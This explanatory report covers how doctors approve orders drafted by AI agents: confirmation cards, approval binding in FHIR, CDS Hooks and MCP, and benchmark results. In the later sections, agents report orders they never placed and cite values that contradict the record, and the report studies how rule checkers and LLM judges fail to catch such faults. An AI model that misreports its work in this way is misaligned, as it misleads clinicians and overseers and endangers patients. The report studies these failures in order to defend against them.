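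The proposal must also make clear whether the assistant is proposing to start, change or stop something. In HL7's FHIR standard, a field called doNotPerform turns a request into an instruction not to do the thing. If the screen left that field out, a doctor could read an instruction to withhold potassium as an order to give it. FHIR also treats a request without a stated priority as routine, so the proposal should show the word "routine" and let the doctor object.

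An assistant should include the unit with every dose it proposes. Thirty mEq of potassium chloride weighs about 2.2 grams, so writing "30 mg" instead of "30 mEq" would give about a seventy-fifth of the intended dose. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, bars staff from writing "1.0 mg" in orders because a reader who misses the decimal point sees 10. Software that formats doses should also omit the trailing zero.

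The assistant should next show the data behind the order, with the time of each item. A potassium of 3.2 from five this morning can determine today's dose, but yesterday's result should not. The assistant should also list searches that found nothing and say how it ran them, because "no other potassium order" is only as reliable as the search behind it. A line reading "searched by drug code only" would have given a reviewer a reason to look for the ondansetron order that Chen and colleagues' agent missed.

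Finally, the proposal should show what the assistant assumed by marking where each detail came from. This is more useful than a single confidence figure, such as 92%, which doesn't tell the doctor which detail to check. If the doctor says "replace her potassium", the drug and the intention come from the doctor, the potassium level of 3.2 comes from the record, and the 30 mEq dose comes from a dosing rule. The assistant may have added "by mouth" on its own. The doctor should check that route first, because nobody has decided it yet.

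### A card or a sentence?

Developers can put all this into a sentence in the chat or onto a card, a small form with a labelled line for each detail. The card is safer mainly because ordinary code can fill it in directly from the tool call that will place the order, so the doctor reads the values that the EHR will receive. A language model writes a chat sentence separately from the tool call. The sentence might give the dose as 30 mEq while the call contains 300, and the doctor would then approve a dose she never saw. An empty line on a card is also easier to spot than a detail missing from a sentence. This argument is based on how the software works, and it doesn't show that doctors read cards attentively.

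Even a structured card can misstate an action if its text comes from a separate source. HL7's *CDS Hooks*, a standard that lets decision-support software suggest actions inside the EHR, already uses cards. Each suggested action has a description for people to read and, if it creates or changes an order, the order itself as a FHIR resource. These are separate fields, so the description could list 250 mg when the order is for 500 mg. To show the doctor the dose that would be ordered, the EHR has to display it from the order.

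When an assistant proposes a change to an existing order, the doctor should see both the old and new values. If she sees only the new version, she has to remember the old one to know what she is approving. Under CDS Hooks, the software sends the whole updated order instead of just the changed fields, but the EHR can compare it with the existing order and show "dose: 20 mEq → 30 mEq".

### Four answers

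"Yes" and "no" leave out two things that doctors often want to do, which are to change the proposal and to deal with it later. Each answer should have a different effect:

| Answer | What happens to the proposal | What happens to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The version on the screen becomes final | The assistant sends that version, once |
| Edit | A new version replaces it and needs approval | Nothing yet |
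| Decline | It ends, with a reason if the doctor gives one | Nothing |
| Close without answering | It stays open until it expires | Nothing |

Declining a proposal and closing it without answering both leave the record unchanged, but only declining is a decision. A doctor might decline potassium because the patient is about to start dialysis. If she closes the card because her phone rang, the patient still has low potassium and nobody has decided what to do about it. The assistant should keep the unanswered proposal visible and may remind her. After a refusal, it can offer an alternative, but it shouldn't propose the same order again unless something has changed, such as a new blood result.

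Editing is simple when the doctor types 40 into the dose field and the button changes to "Order 40 mEq", because one press then confirms exactly what she typed. If she writes "make it forty" in the chat instead, the model has to interpret her words, so the assistant should show her the card again with the new dose before anything is ordered. Some edits affect other parts of the proposal. Switching from tablets to a drip raises questions about the infusion rate and heart monitoring, and the repeat blood test may need a different time. The assistant should work these out again and mark every line that changed.

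### Saying it back

Designers of telephone systems, who had to deal with misheard requests long before language models, distinguish explicit from implicit confirmation. Suppose a caller asks for a train from Torino and the system recognizes the city as "Trento". With explicit confirmation, the system asks "Do you want to leave from Trento?" With implicit confirmation, it includes the city in its next question, "What time do you want to leave from Trento?", and the caller has to notice the error and interrupt.

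Morena Danieli and Elisabetta Gerbino compared explicit and implicit confirmation in an Italian train timetable system in 1995. The version with explicit confirmation completed more requests and needed fewer repairs, but its conversations were longer. In 2005, Dan Bohus and Alexander Rudnicky found that users of a system for booking meeting rooms often failed to correct a wrong value when the system confirmed it only implicitly.

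Implicit confirmation suits lookups. "Mr Smith's last A1C was 7.4" answers the question and shows which patient and test the assistant picked, without a separate confirmation step. It is risky for orders. If the assistant says "I'm ordering 30 mEq. Should the repeat test be at eight?", the doctor's "yes" is about the time of the test, but the software may treat it as approval of the dose as well.

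Hospitals use a form of explicit confirmation for spoken orders. A nurse who takes an order by telephone writes it down and reads it back, and the doctor confirms or corrects it. The Joint Commission made read-back of verbal orders and critical test results one of its patient safety goals in 2003.

The evidence for read-back is encouraging but limited. Joan Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) studied 822 telephone calls in which laboratory staff asked the recipient to repeat the message. This revealed 29 errors, about one in every 28 calls, while staff could still correct them. The study had no comparison group and didn't track patient outcomes. Matt Boyd and colleagues (2014) found that, in simulated medical emergencies, clinicians who read a piece of information back were much more likely to know it afterwards. Attentive clinicians may be more likely both to read information back and to remember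 it, so read-back may not account for the whole difference.

An assistant that takes spoken requests can use read-back too, if it reads back the order rather than the transcript. Repeating "replace her potassium" shows only that the software recognised the words. "Potassium chloride, three zero milliequivalents, by mouth, once, for Maria Keller" includes everything the assistant added, and reading out the digits distinguishes thirty from thirteen.

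Read-back can be a weaker check with an assistant than with a nurse. A doctor who phones an order to a nurse has a dose in mind and compares it with the one she hears. A doctor who asks an assistant to "replace her potassium" can tell from the read-back that it understood the drug, but she may never have thought of a number, so she has nothing to compare with "three zero". To check the dose, she needs the blood result, its time and the dosing rule, which are hard to follow by ear. Voice works well for making the request, but the assistant should wait to take her answer until she can see a screen.

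### An approval for one version only

Suppose the card appears at 07:10 with a potassium of 3.2 and a dose of 30 mEq. The doctor reads it and turns to talk to the patient. Meanwhile, the agent runs again and raises the dose to 40 mEq. At 07:20 she presses "approve", still thinking the dose is 30. If the software treats her answer as "yes to the potassium order", it sends a dose that nobody has approved. The software must apply her approval only to the exact order that was on her screen when she read it.

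The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard through which Epic plans to let outside agents connect, lets a program pause to ask the user a question. The current version, dated 28 July 2026, changed how this works. In MCP, the client is the application the user works in, and the server is the program that offers tools, such as one for placing orders. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describes the exchange. The client asks the server to place an order. Before placing it, the server returns a question for the user and a block of data that only the server can interpret. The client shows the question, then resends the original request with the user's answer and the unaltered block.

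The server can use the block to tie the answer to the order. The specification recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the request's main details in the block. A digest is a short code computed from a text, and changing 30 to 300 in the text produces a different code. When the request comes back, the server computes the digest again and rejects the request if the codes differ. It also rejects an answer that comes from another user or arrives after the expiry time. If the block affects what the server is allowed to do, the server must protect it cryptographically so that nobody can alter it along the way.

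These checks still leave two gaps for a hospital to close. The first is that an approval valid for ten minutes could be used twice in that time to place the same order, and the patient would get 60 mEq. Model Context Protocol warns about this and requires servers that need single-use approvals to enforce that limit themselves.

The other gap is that the digest covers the request but not the patient's condition. If the laboratory reports a new potassium of 4.1 at 07:12, the digest still matches, even though the reason for the order no longer applies. The server should therefore check the latest potassium just before it places the order, and ask the doctor to confirm again if the result has changed.

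MCP doesn't specify how short a "short expiry" is, and one number wouldn't suit every order. A referral can reasonably wait until the afternoon. The potassium proposal could lapse after 20 minutes, or sooner if a new potassium or kidney result comes in. A sensible rule is to ask again whenever a line on the card would read differently, except for lines such as "two hours ago" that change with time. Asking again because a tablet name was reformatted would use up attention the doctor needs for real changes.

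### Buttons and bundles

Small design choices on a screen can have large effects on what doctors order. Mitesh Patel and colleagues reported in 2016 that the share of generic prescriptions at one health system rose from about 75% to 98% after it changed its EHR to prescribe generics unless the doctor ticked a box. That default was usually the right choice, but a default that approves whatever an assistant has drafted would have just as strong an effect when the draft is wrong.

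An assistant should fill in the dose on a proposed drug order, but it shouldn't preselect the "approve" button. If the doctor has to enter the dose herself, the assistant saves her no work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server attach a default value to each field, and its *Elicitation* (2026) recommends that clients fill these in before showing the form. CDS Hooks lets software mark a suggestion as recommended, and the EHR may then preselect it. Neither standard requires the "approve" button to be preselected. In a chat window, the doctor is often typing when the card appears, so if "approve" is preselected, pressing Enter to send her message could approve the order. The button should also name the action, such as "Order 30 mEq by mouth" instead of "OK", so that she sees the dose again before approving it.

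The potassium request produces two actions, the drug and the repeat blood test. In CDS Hooks, choosing a suggestion means choosing every action in it, so a doctor who wants only the drug would have to reject both or delete the test afterwards. A developer can avoid this by putting the drug and the test in separate suggestions on one card. One reason to bundle them is that the test checks that the drug worked and didn't overshoot. The card could let the doctor drop the test but show a note that no potassium check would follow. FHIR supports this arrangement because orders that one person authorises together can share an identifier, while each generally keeps its own status.

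Bundles of unrelated orders are harder to defend. Suppose an overnight routine drafts 20 orders for 20 patients, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%. A doctor who presses "approve all" without reading would let at least one wrong order through on about one morning in three. An "approve all" button is reasonable for actions that wouldn't have needed individual approval, such as routine repeat tests, but the doctor should have to answer each drug order separately.

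### In the chat or in the ordering screen

When the assistant asks for approval in the chat, the doctor still remembers what she asked for and can answer with one press. The ordering screen takes longer to open, but it shows the patient's other orders and allergies. When she signs there, the EHR can also run its usual checks on the draft. An approval in the chat may bypass those checks, depending on how the hospital has connected the two systems.

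Many designs could use both a chat card, where the doctor confirms what she meant, and an ordering screen, where she signs. But she may approve the card quickly because she expects to check the order when she signs, and then sign quickly because she has already approved the card. She should therefore answer a different question at each step. The chat card could display "Is this what you meant?" and save a draft, while only the ordering screen has a button that makes the order live. When no doctor is in the conversation, a separate review screen makes more sense, like the "clinician cockpit" in g-AMIE, a Google research system that interviews patients.

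### How the standards record the answer

FHIR uses a field called "intent" to distinguish suggestions from orders. HL7's *RequestIntent* (2023) defines a proposal as a suggestion from someone or something that doesn't intend to ensure it happens and gives no authorisation to act. An order includes that authorisation. Software can't turn one into the other by changing the field. HL7's *Order Initiation*, part of a draft guide to ordering, requires a new order that links to the proposal through "basedOn".

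A draft order, by contrast, has the intent "order" from the start, and when the doctor signs it, only its status changes, from draft to active. An assistant can use either method. If it files a proposal for 30 mEq and the doctor orders 40, the record holds both, with a link between them. If she changes a draft from 30 to 40 and signs it, the current version shows only 40, and an investigator has to look through earlier versions to find the assistant's dose. Separate proposals therefore make it much easier to count how often doctors change the assistant's doses, and in which direction.

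In CDS Hooks, the EHR reports the doctor's answer to the software that made the suggestion. It marks the card as "accepted" or "overridden" and gives the time. An override can also include a reason, chosen from a list or written in the doctor's own words. There is no value for "edited", so a doctor who accepts 30 mEq and then changes it to 40 may appear in the feedback as having accepted. If she ignores the card, the EHR sends nothing, partly because she may still act on it later.

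MCP defines three replies to a request for user input. "Accept" means the user explicitly approved and submitted the form, and the reply contains the submitted values, including any edits she made. "Decline" means she explicitly refused. "Cancel" means the request ended without a choice, for example because she pressed Escape or clicked outside the window, or because the browser failed to load. The specification suggests offering alternatives after a decline and asking again later after a cancel.

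| Answer | FHIR | CDS Hooks | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | New order linked to the proposal | "accepted" | "accept" |
| Edit | New order with changed values, same link | No separate value | "accept" with the changed values |
| Decline | Proposal can be marked "revoked" | "overridden", reason optional | "decline" |
| Close | Proposal stays as it was | "overridden" if dismissed, nothing if ignored | "cancel" |

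The last row shows a problem with combining logs from several systems. When a doctor closes a card with the X in the corner, MCP records that she made no choice, while CDS Hooks can record the same click as an override without a reason. A hospital that adds the two together would overstate how often doctors disagree with the assistant.

An MCP server can send the user to a web page instead of showing a form, for example to log in. An "accept" reply then means only that the user agreed to open the page. If a hospital sent doctors to a signing page this way, software that treated "accept" as a signature would place orders that nobody had signed. The reply also contains no proof that a person pressed the button. MCP requires clients to offer clear ways to decline and cancel, but the server has to rely on the client to ask the user.

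Each maker of decision-support software currently writes its own list of reasons for overriding a recommendation. HL7's *Artifacts Summary* for the next version of CDS Hooks adds standard codes, and HL7's *Non-Adherence Reason Categories ValueSet* groups them under six headings: the recommendation doesn't apply to the patient; it came at a bad time or to the wrong person; the recipient disputes the evidence; the recipient is worried about the outcome; the recommendation conflicts with the patient's preferences; or it is impractical. A separate "patient refuses" code remains available, but HL7 discourages using it alone because it doesn't explain the refusal. None of the headings plainly fits an assistant that misunderstood the request, so a hospital that wants to count those errors should add "not what I asked for" to the list.

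All three standards are changing, so developers need to check which version their EHR supports. FHIR's current version is 5.0.0, and HL7's *FHIRVersion* (2026) shows Release 6 in its second full ballot in July. The published version of CDS Hooks, 2.0.1, builds on the older FHIR Release 4. HL7 was preparing CDS Hooks 3.0.0 for release in late November, according to its *Validation Results for CDSHooks* (2026). The July version of MCP is not compatible with the previous way of asking users questions, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes. A confirmation step written for the November 2025 version must be rewritten to work with a server that uses only the July version.

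### Dragon Copilot and Oracle

Two products that listen to appointments and suggest orders leave different steps to the doctor. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot picks out orders that the doctor mentions aloud. According to Microsoft's *Manage orders*, each one appears as a numbered line of text, worded to work as a search term in the EHR. The doctor can edit or copy the text, then find the matching order herself. Microsoft calls the suggestions "memory aids" and tells doctors to state clearly that they want to place an order, because the software uses strict criteria to recognise one.

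Hospitals can also connect the suggestions to the EHR, which then matches each suggestion to one or more of its own orders and shows a list to choose from. Microsoft's *Manage orders in DAX Copilot for Epic* describes the same arrangement for Epic's customers, whose own support staff have to set it up. Microsoft goes further in its marketing, promising that with supported EHRs, orders are "directly entered into the EHR order module". A buyer should ask whether that means a list of options, an unsigned draft or something closer to a finished order, because what the doctor still has to do differs in each case.

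Oracle's Clinical AI Agent fills in more of the order. HLTH's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (2026), a summary by a health conference organiser, describes software that infers the likely dose, frequency and preferred pharmacy from a spoken drug name, then produces a structured order for review. Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent* reports that it can also draft referrals. Oracle's product page mentions drafted orders but doesn't describe the screen where the physician approves them.

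If a doctor says "let's give her some potassium", Dragon Copilot's basic version leaves the doctor to find the product and settle the dose. This takes longer but makes the doctor think about the dose. The selection list saves some of that time but adds the risk of clicking the line above the intended one. Oracle's approach may produce a complete order that displays an inferred dose in the same way as the drug the doctor named. This saves more work, but it relies much more on the screen marking the inferred details. Before buying, a hospital can test this by asking for a draft with an inferred dose and checking whether a doctor can tell which parts were spoken.

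### Two cards for "replace her potassium"

Both of these cards are illustrations and not medical guidance. They use the dosing rule from the MedAgentBench test, with a fictional patient on a Wednesday morning. The bad one is short:

> **Low potassium.** I'll replace it per protocol and recheck tomorrow. OK?
>
> **[Yes]** (preselected)  [Cancel]

The good one takes longer to read:

| Potassium replacement | Prepared Wednesday 07:10, not yet ordered |
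|---|---|
| Patient | Maria Keller, born 14 March 1951, hospital number 4471902 |
| Order 1 | START potassium chloride tablets, **30 mEq** by mouth, once, now, routine |
| Order 2 | Blood potassium, Thursday 08:00, routine |
| Based on | Potassium **3.2 mEq/L**, Wednesday 05:00 |
| Dose rule | 10 mEq for each 0.1 below 3.5 |
| Also checked | No other active potassium order found, including free-text orders |
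| Please check | Creatinine 1.1 mg/dL is from **Monday**, with none since. "By mouth" is assumed: no record of whether she can swallow tablets. |
| Expires | 07:30, or when a new potassium or creatinine result arrives |
| Answers | [Order 30 mEq by mouth]  [Order blood test]  [Change]  [Don't order]  [Decide later] |

The bad card is accurate but leaves out the patient's name and the dose. It says "per protocol" without stating the rule, and "Cancel" could mean either "no" or "not now". A doctor could approve it with the previous patient's chart open and never notice the mistake. On the good card, the warning about creatinine gives her a reason to wait for today's kidney result before she gives potassium. If the search had missed this morning's 4.1 and returned yesterday's 3.2, the "Based on" line would read "Tuesday 05:00", and she could ask why there was no result from today.

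## Can software catch a faulty proposal before a person reviews it?

Software can check much of the potassium card before the doctor sees it. It can compare the 3.2 on the card with the latest result in the record, redo the dose calculation and confirm that the order has the right patient's number. If a check fails, the software can block the proposal, return it to the agent or show the doctor a warning. Whether this is worth doing depends on how often agents make mistakes and how often the checks flag sound proposals.

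### How often agents get record tasks wrong

On MedAgentBench, the set of 300 short tasks that supplied the potassium rule, results vary widely between agents. The best agent in the original test completed about 70% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues reached 91% with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, by improving the tools and instructions, and 98% once the agent could keep notes on its failures. Scores were much lower in the most recent runs, from November 2026. For *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the same tasks and 15 similar ones. The benchmark's grader accepted 48% of the runs by gpt-oss 120B and 45% of those by Qwen3 32B. A hospital that builds its own agent can't assume the agent will come near 98%.

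Longer tasks are harder. Tasks in *PhysicianBench* take 27 tool calls on average, and to complete one, an agent must pass every checkpoint, of which there are about seven. In May 2026, GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models, completed 46% of tasks on a single attempt but succeeded on all three attempts for only 28%. An agent with a 46% success rate could still be getting most steps right. If the checkpoints were independent, it would be passing each one about 89% of the time.

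*MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) repeated these tasks in October with some newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 78% of the intermediate steps but had an estimated 17% chance of completing a task at least once in three attempts. GPT-5.5 scored 38% on that second measure, compared with 57% in the May test, so the set-up around a model also affects its score.

GPT-5.5 failed more often by leaving out a detail, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning, than by reaching a plainly wrong conclusion, which was rare. About a fifth of its failed checkpoints concerned carrying out an action. In these, the agent had usually described the right order in its note but never created it in the record. A doctor who read only the note would think the order existed.

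An agent can also fail to propose something the patient needs. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in simulated visits to a general practitioner, using 485 real cases, 201 of which needed a referral to a specialist. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best diagnostic accuracy, at 70.0%, but missed 67.2% of the required referrals. GPT-5.4 missed 51.2%. Kimi K2.6 missed 40.3%, but it referred 71.8% of the patients whom a general practitioner could have managed. The right answers reflect the referral habits of one primary-care network, and another network might count some of these misses differently. Software that checks an agent's proposals cannot catch a missed referral, because the agent never proposed it.

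Newer models diagnose better but still often miss required clinical actions. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a September test of 31 models on 333 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 made the right diagnosis 90.7% of the time but completed all the required actions in only 49.8% of tasks. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 87.4% and 39.3%. The older GPT-5.4 completed them all most often, in 53.2% of tasks.

### Catalogues and fixed rules

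The simplest check looks up each detail of a proposal in a list. Carbon Health, a chain of American clinics, describes how it does this in *Delivering Real-time Clinical Orders using AI* (2025). Its software monitors the conversation during an appointment for signs that the clinician intends to order something. When it finds one, a language model trained on a single type of order drafts a suggestion. Carbon Health first tried one model for all types, but it mixed them up and, for example, gave lab tests a dosage.

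The software then compares each suggestion with clinically approved catalogues of drugs, tests and procedures. It checks that a suggested drug exists, that the dose is within limits and that the clinic can supply the order. It also looks up earlier orders from the same appointment to avoid duplicates. The clinician sees the suggestion only after these checks, and can then add, edit or skip it. The whole process takes less than eight seconds, and more than 500 clinicians had used it in over 100,000 appointments by September 2025. Carbon Health's account doesn't include figures for how many suggestions the checks stopped or how many wrong ones got through.

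A catalogue check would probably stop an order for 300 mEq of oral potassium. It wouldn't stop an order for 30 mEq for a patient whose latest potassium is 4.1, because the drug is real and the dose is ordinary. To catch that error, the software needs a rule that checks the order against the patient's record, such as "no potassium replacement unless the latest result is below 3.5".

Ghafouri wrote a checker with rules of this kind. It verified the patient's identity, recalculated doses and confirmed that the agent had looked up the required lab result before ordering. It also compared the values the agent reported with those the record system had returned, and the orders the agent reported placing with those it had submitted. If the agent decided that no order was needed, the checker confirmed that the agent had looked at the relevant result first.

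Such rules produce the same result every time and can identify the exact line that failed. But someone has to write a rule for each type of order, and hospitals disagree even about the rules for potassium. A rule also can't determine what the doctor wanted. If she asked for a magnesium test and the agent ordered a calcium test, both codes are valid, and a rule that only checks whether the code exists will pass the order.

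### A second model as judge

Developers can use a language model to compare a request with the resulting order, instead of writing a separate rule for each case. They call a model used this way a judge. It reads what the agent did and returns a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", usually with an explanation.

Measuring how well judges work is harder than it looks. A judge that marks everything unsafe catches every error and is useless. Ghafouri therefore tested judges on pairs of runs. Each pair had a sound run and a copy into which Ghafouri had put exactly one error. The measure of success, called paired discrimination, is:

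Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching sound runs flagged

A judge that flags 54 of 60 faulty runs and 6 of 60 sound ones scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while one that flags all 120 runs scores 1 − 1 = 0.

Ghafouri had the two open-weight agents attempt all 315 tasks twice each, for 1,260 runs, and kept as sound only those that passed both the benchmark's grader and the rule checker. Scripted runs filled the gaps, especially for drug orders, where 32 of the 34 sound runs were scripted. Ghafouri then made 416 faulty runs from the resulting 193 sound ones, covering eight types of error. To test whether judges were reacting to any edit at all, Ghafouri also made 60 copies with harmless changes, such as reordered fields, and the judges mostly did not react to them.

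Six open-weight models acted as judges: two sizes of Qwen3, two of gpt-oss, Gemma 3 27B, and MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma 3 trained on medical data. Ghafouri varied how much of each run they saw. When they saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they couldn't tell faulty runs from sound ones with the same answer (Δ = −0.01), because the text they read was identical. They also flagged 56% of the sound runs as faulty.

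Adding the agent's tool calls helped, but the judges still flagged 39% of sound runs when Ghafouri asked them to examine each step. Adding the record's responses as well cut false alarms to 7% and raised discrimination by 0.39. Also including the agent's written reasoning brought no overall improvement. Changing the judges' instructions, for example by giving them a clinical safety checklist, changed the scores by at most 0.10. A developer with limited time should therefore give the judge the record's data before refining its prompt.

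Other tests suggest that judges do well when they are given the facts. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a GPT-5.4 mini judge that received the correct data from the record agreed with trained annotators on 95% of 3,864 scoring items. But it also had a list of what a good answer should contain, and nobody has such a list for a new order on a morning round.

### Which faults got through

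The table shows the share of each type of fault that Ghafouri's rules and a majority of the six judges caught. The judges saw the complete run, including the agent's reasoning.

| Fault | What changed in the run | Faulty runs | Rules | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | A search or order uses another real patient's number | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong dose | Potassium or magnesium dose is ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
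| Wrong unit | The number stays, but mEq becomes mg, for example | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Ignored result | An order despite a normal result, or none despite a low one | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped check | The lab lookup is missing, but the order remains | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | The agent cites a value that contradicts the record | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| False completion | The agent reports an order that it never sent | 60 | 100% | 90% |
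| Wrong code | A valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the judges caught 97% of the faults. The judges caught all the wrong codes, which the rules missed entirely. Some orders that ignored a lab result got past the judges, but the rules caught every one. For every type of fault except misreported values, either the rules or the judges caught all the runs, so the 3% that both missed, about a dozen runs, must all be misreported values. That is roughly one in five of the 60 runs with that fault.

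Adding more judges is a poor substitute for rules. Combining all six raised discrimination only from 0.81, the score of the best single judge, to about 0.85, because they tended to miss the same faults. Medical training didn't help either. MedGemma scored 0.73, against 0.81 for the general model of the same size, and it was the only judge to miss any of the nine tenfold overdoses, missing four.

The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 runs with a skipped lab check, because the final order was right. Among 587 ordinary runs, with no planted faults, that the grader had accepted, the rule checker found nine in which the agent correctly placed no order but had never looked up the result that justified this. No patient would have been harmed in those nine cases, but an agent that doesn't look will sooner or later leave a low potassium untreated, and its score on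 the easy cases can't be used to predict this.

### Why misreported values are hard to catch

Suppose an agent searches for a patient's last A1C result, gets 7.4 from the record and reports 9.4. It used the right patient and the right test, so the only sign of an error is that the two numbers differ, and the 7.4 may be buried in a long block of data. A judge that can't see the record's responses can't compare the numbers. Showing the judge those responses raised discrimination for these faults by 0.64, more than the average gain across all faults.

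Also showing the agent's reasoning then reduced it by 0.18. The reasoning may repeat the false value as fact, so the judge reads a consistent account and has less reason to go back to the data. Ghafouri's experiment measured the drop but didn't isolate its cause.

Some judges detected the contradiction but didn't treat it as a safety problem. Ghafouri read 40 explanations that accompanied "safe" verdicts on misreported values, and nine of them mentioned that the reported number didn't match the record. Developers might recover some of these cases by asking a separate question, such as "does every reported value match the record?" The gap is still serious, because most judges missed 18 faults that could cause a patient at least temporary harm, and all 18 were misreported values.

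Using ordinary code to fill in a card from the record avoids these errors. The model can still misstate a value in its chat message or in a note, so those texts need a separate check.

### Three false warnings for each real one

A judge with good scores can still produce mostly false warnings if faults are rare. The share of warnings that are real is:

sr ÷ (sr + f(1 − r))

Here r is the share of proposals that are faulty, s is the share of faulty proposals the judge flags, and f is the share of sound proposals it flags. Gemma 3, one of the two best judges, flagged 85% of faults and about 2.6% of sound runs.

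A doctor who reviews 40 proposals on each of 250 working days reviews 10,000 a year. If 1% are faulty, Gemma 3 flags 85 of the 100 faulty proposals and about 257 of the 9,900 sound ones. The doctor gets about 342 warnings, of which 85, or 25%, are real. This matches Ghafouri's result for the strongest judge. If 5% of proposals were faulty, 63% of the warnings would be real.

Either rate is possible. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) found that the share of office tasks in which an agent did unintended harm, such as emailing the wrong person, fell from 26% with GPT-4 in 2024 to 1.9% with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These rates may not hold in clinical work, but if 1.9% of proposals were faulty, about 39% of Gemma 3's warnings would be real. As agents make fewer errors, a larger share of the same judge's warnings will be false.

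For the doctor, 25% is less bad than it sounds, because the total is small. She would see between one and two warnings a day, and a real one about every three days. The other judges would give her a very different year. These figures apply Ghafouri's rounded rates to the same 10,000 proposals with 1% faulty, so the smaller numbers are approximate:

| Judge | Warnings a year | Warnings a day | Share that are real | Faults without a warning |
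|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average judge that sees only the final answer | 5,600 | 22 | 1% | 44 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 1,480 | 6 | 6% | 4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 340 | 1 to 2 | 25% | 15 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 170 | Under 1 | About 40% | 29 |

The judge that is given only the answer doesn't help here, because only one in a hundred of its warnings is correct, and picking proposals at random would find faulty ones at the same rate.

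The choice among the others depends on how much harm a wrong order can do. Compared with Gemma 3, gpt-oss 120B catches 11 more faults a year but gives about 1,130 more false warnings, or around 100 for each extra catch. If each takes two minutes to dismiss, an extra catch takes more than three hours of the doctor's time. That is worthwhile for potassium by drip, where the earlier example put the loss from a wrong order at 10,000 minutes, but far too long for a needless blood test that wastes five. A hospital could use gpt-oss 120B for dangerous drugs only and leave routine tests to the rules. This calculation also holds only if the doctor reads the hundredth false warning as carefully as the first, and research on alert fatigue gives reasons to doubt that.

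Showing only the warnings a judge is sure about is difficult with Ghafouri's judges, because many gave high confidence scores to "safe" verdicts although the prompt had asked for the probability that the run was unsafe. A threshold on the raw score would therefore have flagged the wrong runs. The judges also weren't fully consistent, reaching the same verdict 93.4% of the time when they assessed a run again.

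The software can also return a failed proposal to the agent, so the doctor never sees the first attempt. Tang and Wang tested a broader version of this idea, a layer of software around the agent that helps it gather evidence, verifies its actions, checks its permissions and helps it recover from errors. On the PhysicianBench tasks, the chance of at least one success in three attempts rose for seven of eight models. It rose by seven percentage points for GPT-5.5 and five for Claude Sonnet 5, but stayed below 50% for both. Because the layer did several things, the result doesn't show how much the verification contributed.

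### How far the 97% carries

Ghafouri's result comes from one simulated record system with short tasks, and each faulty run had a single error. A real agent that picks the wrong patient may then misread a result and calculate a dose from it, which could make the fault easier or harder to spot. Fixed rules that no clinician had reviewed determined the levels of harm. Only 12 faults were rated most serious, too few to tell whether judges catch such faults reliably.

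The study also can't show how many false alarms would accompany the 97% in practice. Every sound run had to pass the rule checker to enter the study, so the checker's false-alarm rate on those runs was zero by design. In a hospital, a rule that requires a recent potassium result would also fire when the doctor had just read one off a bedside machine that doesn't send results to the record. Until someone counts these cases, nobody can calculate what share of the combined warnings would be real.

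The share of faults caught also depends on the mix of faults. Misreported values made up 60 of the 416 faulty runs, about 14%. If they made up half of an agent's errors, a majority of judges would catch about 65% of all faults instead of 87%. The table also doesn't cover the most common weakness in GPAGENTBENCH-2K, which is failing to suggest a referral that the agent should have suggested based on the whole history.

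Stronger judges would probably do better, since Ghafouri's were all open-weight models and the larger models in each family beat the smaller ones, but they may still not do well enough. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks in which an agent must find every error the researchers planted in hospital data, such as impossible vital signs. These tasks were among the difficult ones for the six agents tested, including Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest overall success rate at 57.3%.

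### What the doctor needs to see as well

A doctor who sees only "Order 30 mEq by mouth" is in the same position as the judges that saw only the final answer. She can't tell whether the agent skipped a lab check, because the order looks the same either way. The card should therefore also list any expected lookup that the agent didn't make, for example "Creatinine: not checked".

The interface should probably hide the agent's reasoning behind a button. The reasoning didn't help the judges overall and made them worse at catching false values. Doctors may use it differently, but they should still look at a potassium value before reading a fluent explanation of why it is low.

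Warnings should show the specific discrepancy. If a warning is vague, the doctor has to search the chart, and three times out of four she will find nothing. A warning such as "This order uses 3.2 from Tuesday. The record has 4.1 from today, 05:00" takes a few seconds to judge, so a false warning takes little of her time and a real one is hard to dismiss.

The card should also show which checks ran. The absence of a warning may mean that an order for a common drug passed six rules and a judge, or that nobody has written a rule for a rare drug yet. In the second case, the doctor should know that she is the first to check the dose.

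## Do clinicians notice errors in what an AI has drafted?

The worked examples so far mostly assumed that a reviewer misses 30% of wrong proposals. In the experiment closest to a doctor approving an assistant's draft, physicians missed about two thirds. One likely reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a doctor to act on wrong advice, or to overlook a danger because the output didn't include it.

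### Four faulty drafts out of eighteen

Biro and colleagues published the experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington each handled 18 patient messages in a simulation. Every message came with an AI-drafted reply, which the physician could edit before sending.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that four of the drafts were faulty. One misspelled the name of a drug, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition in which a lack of insulin lets acid build up in the blood.

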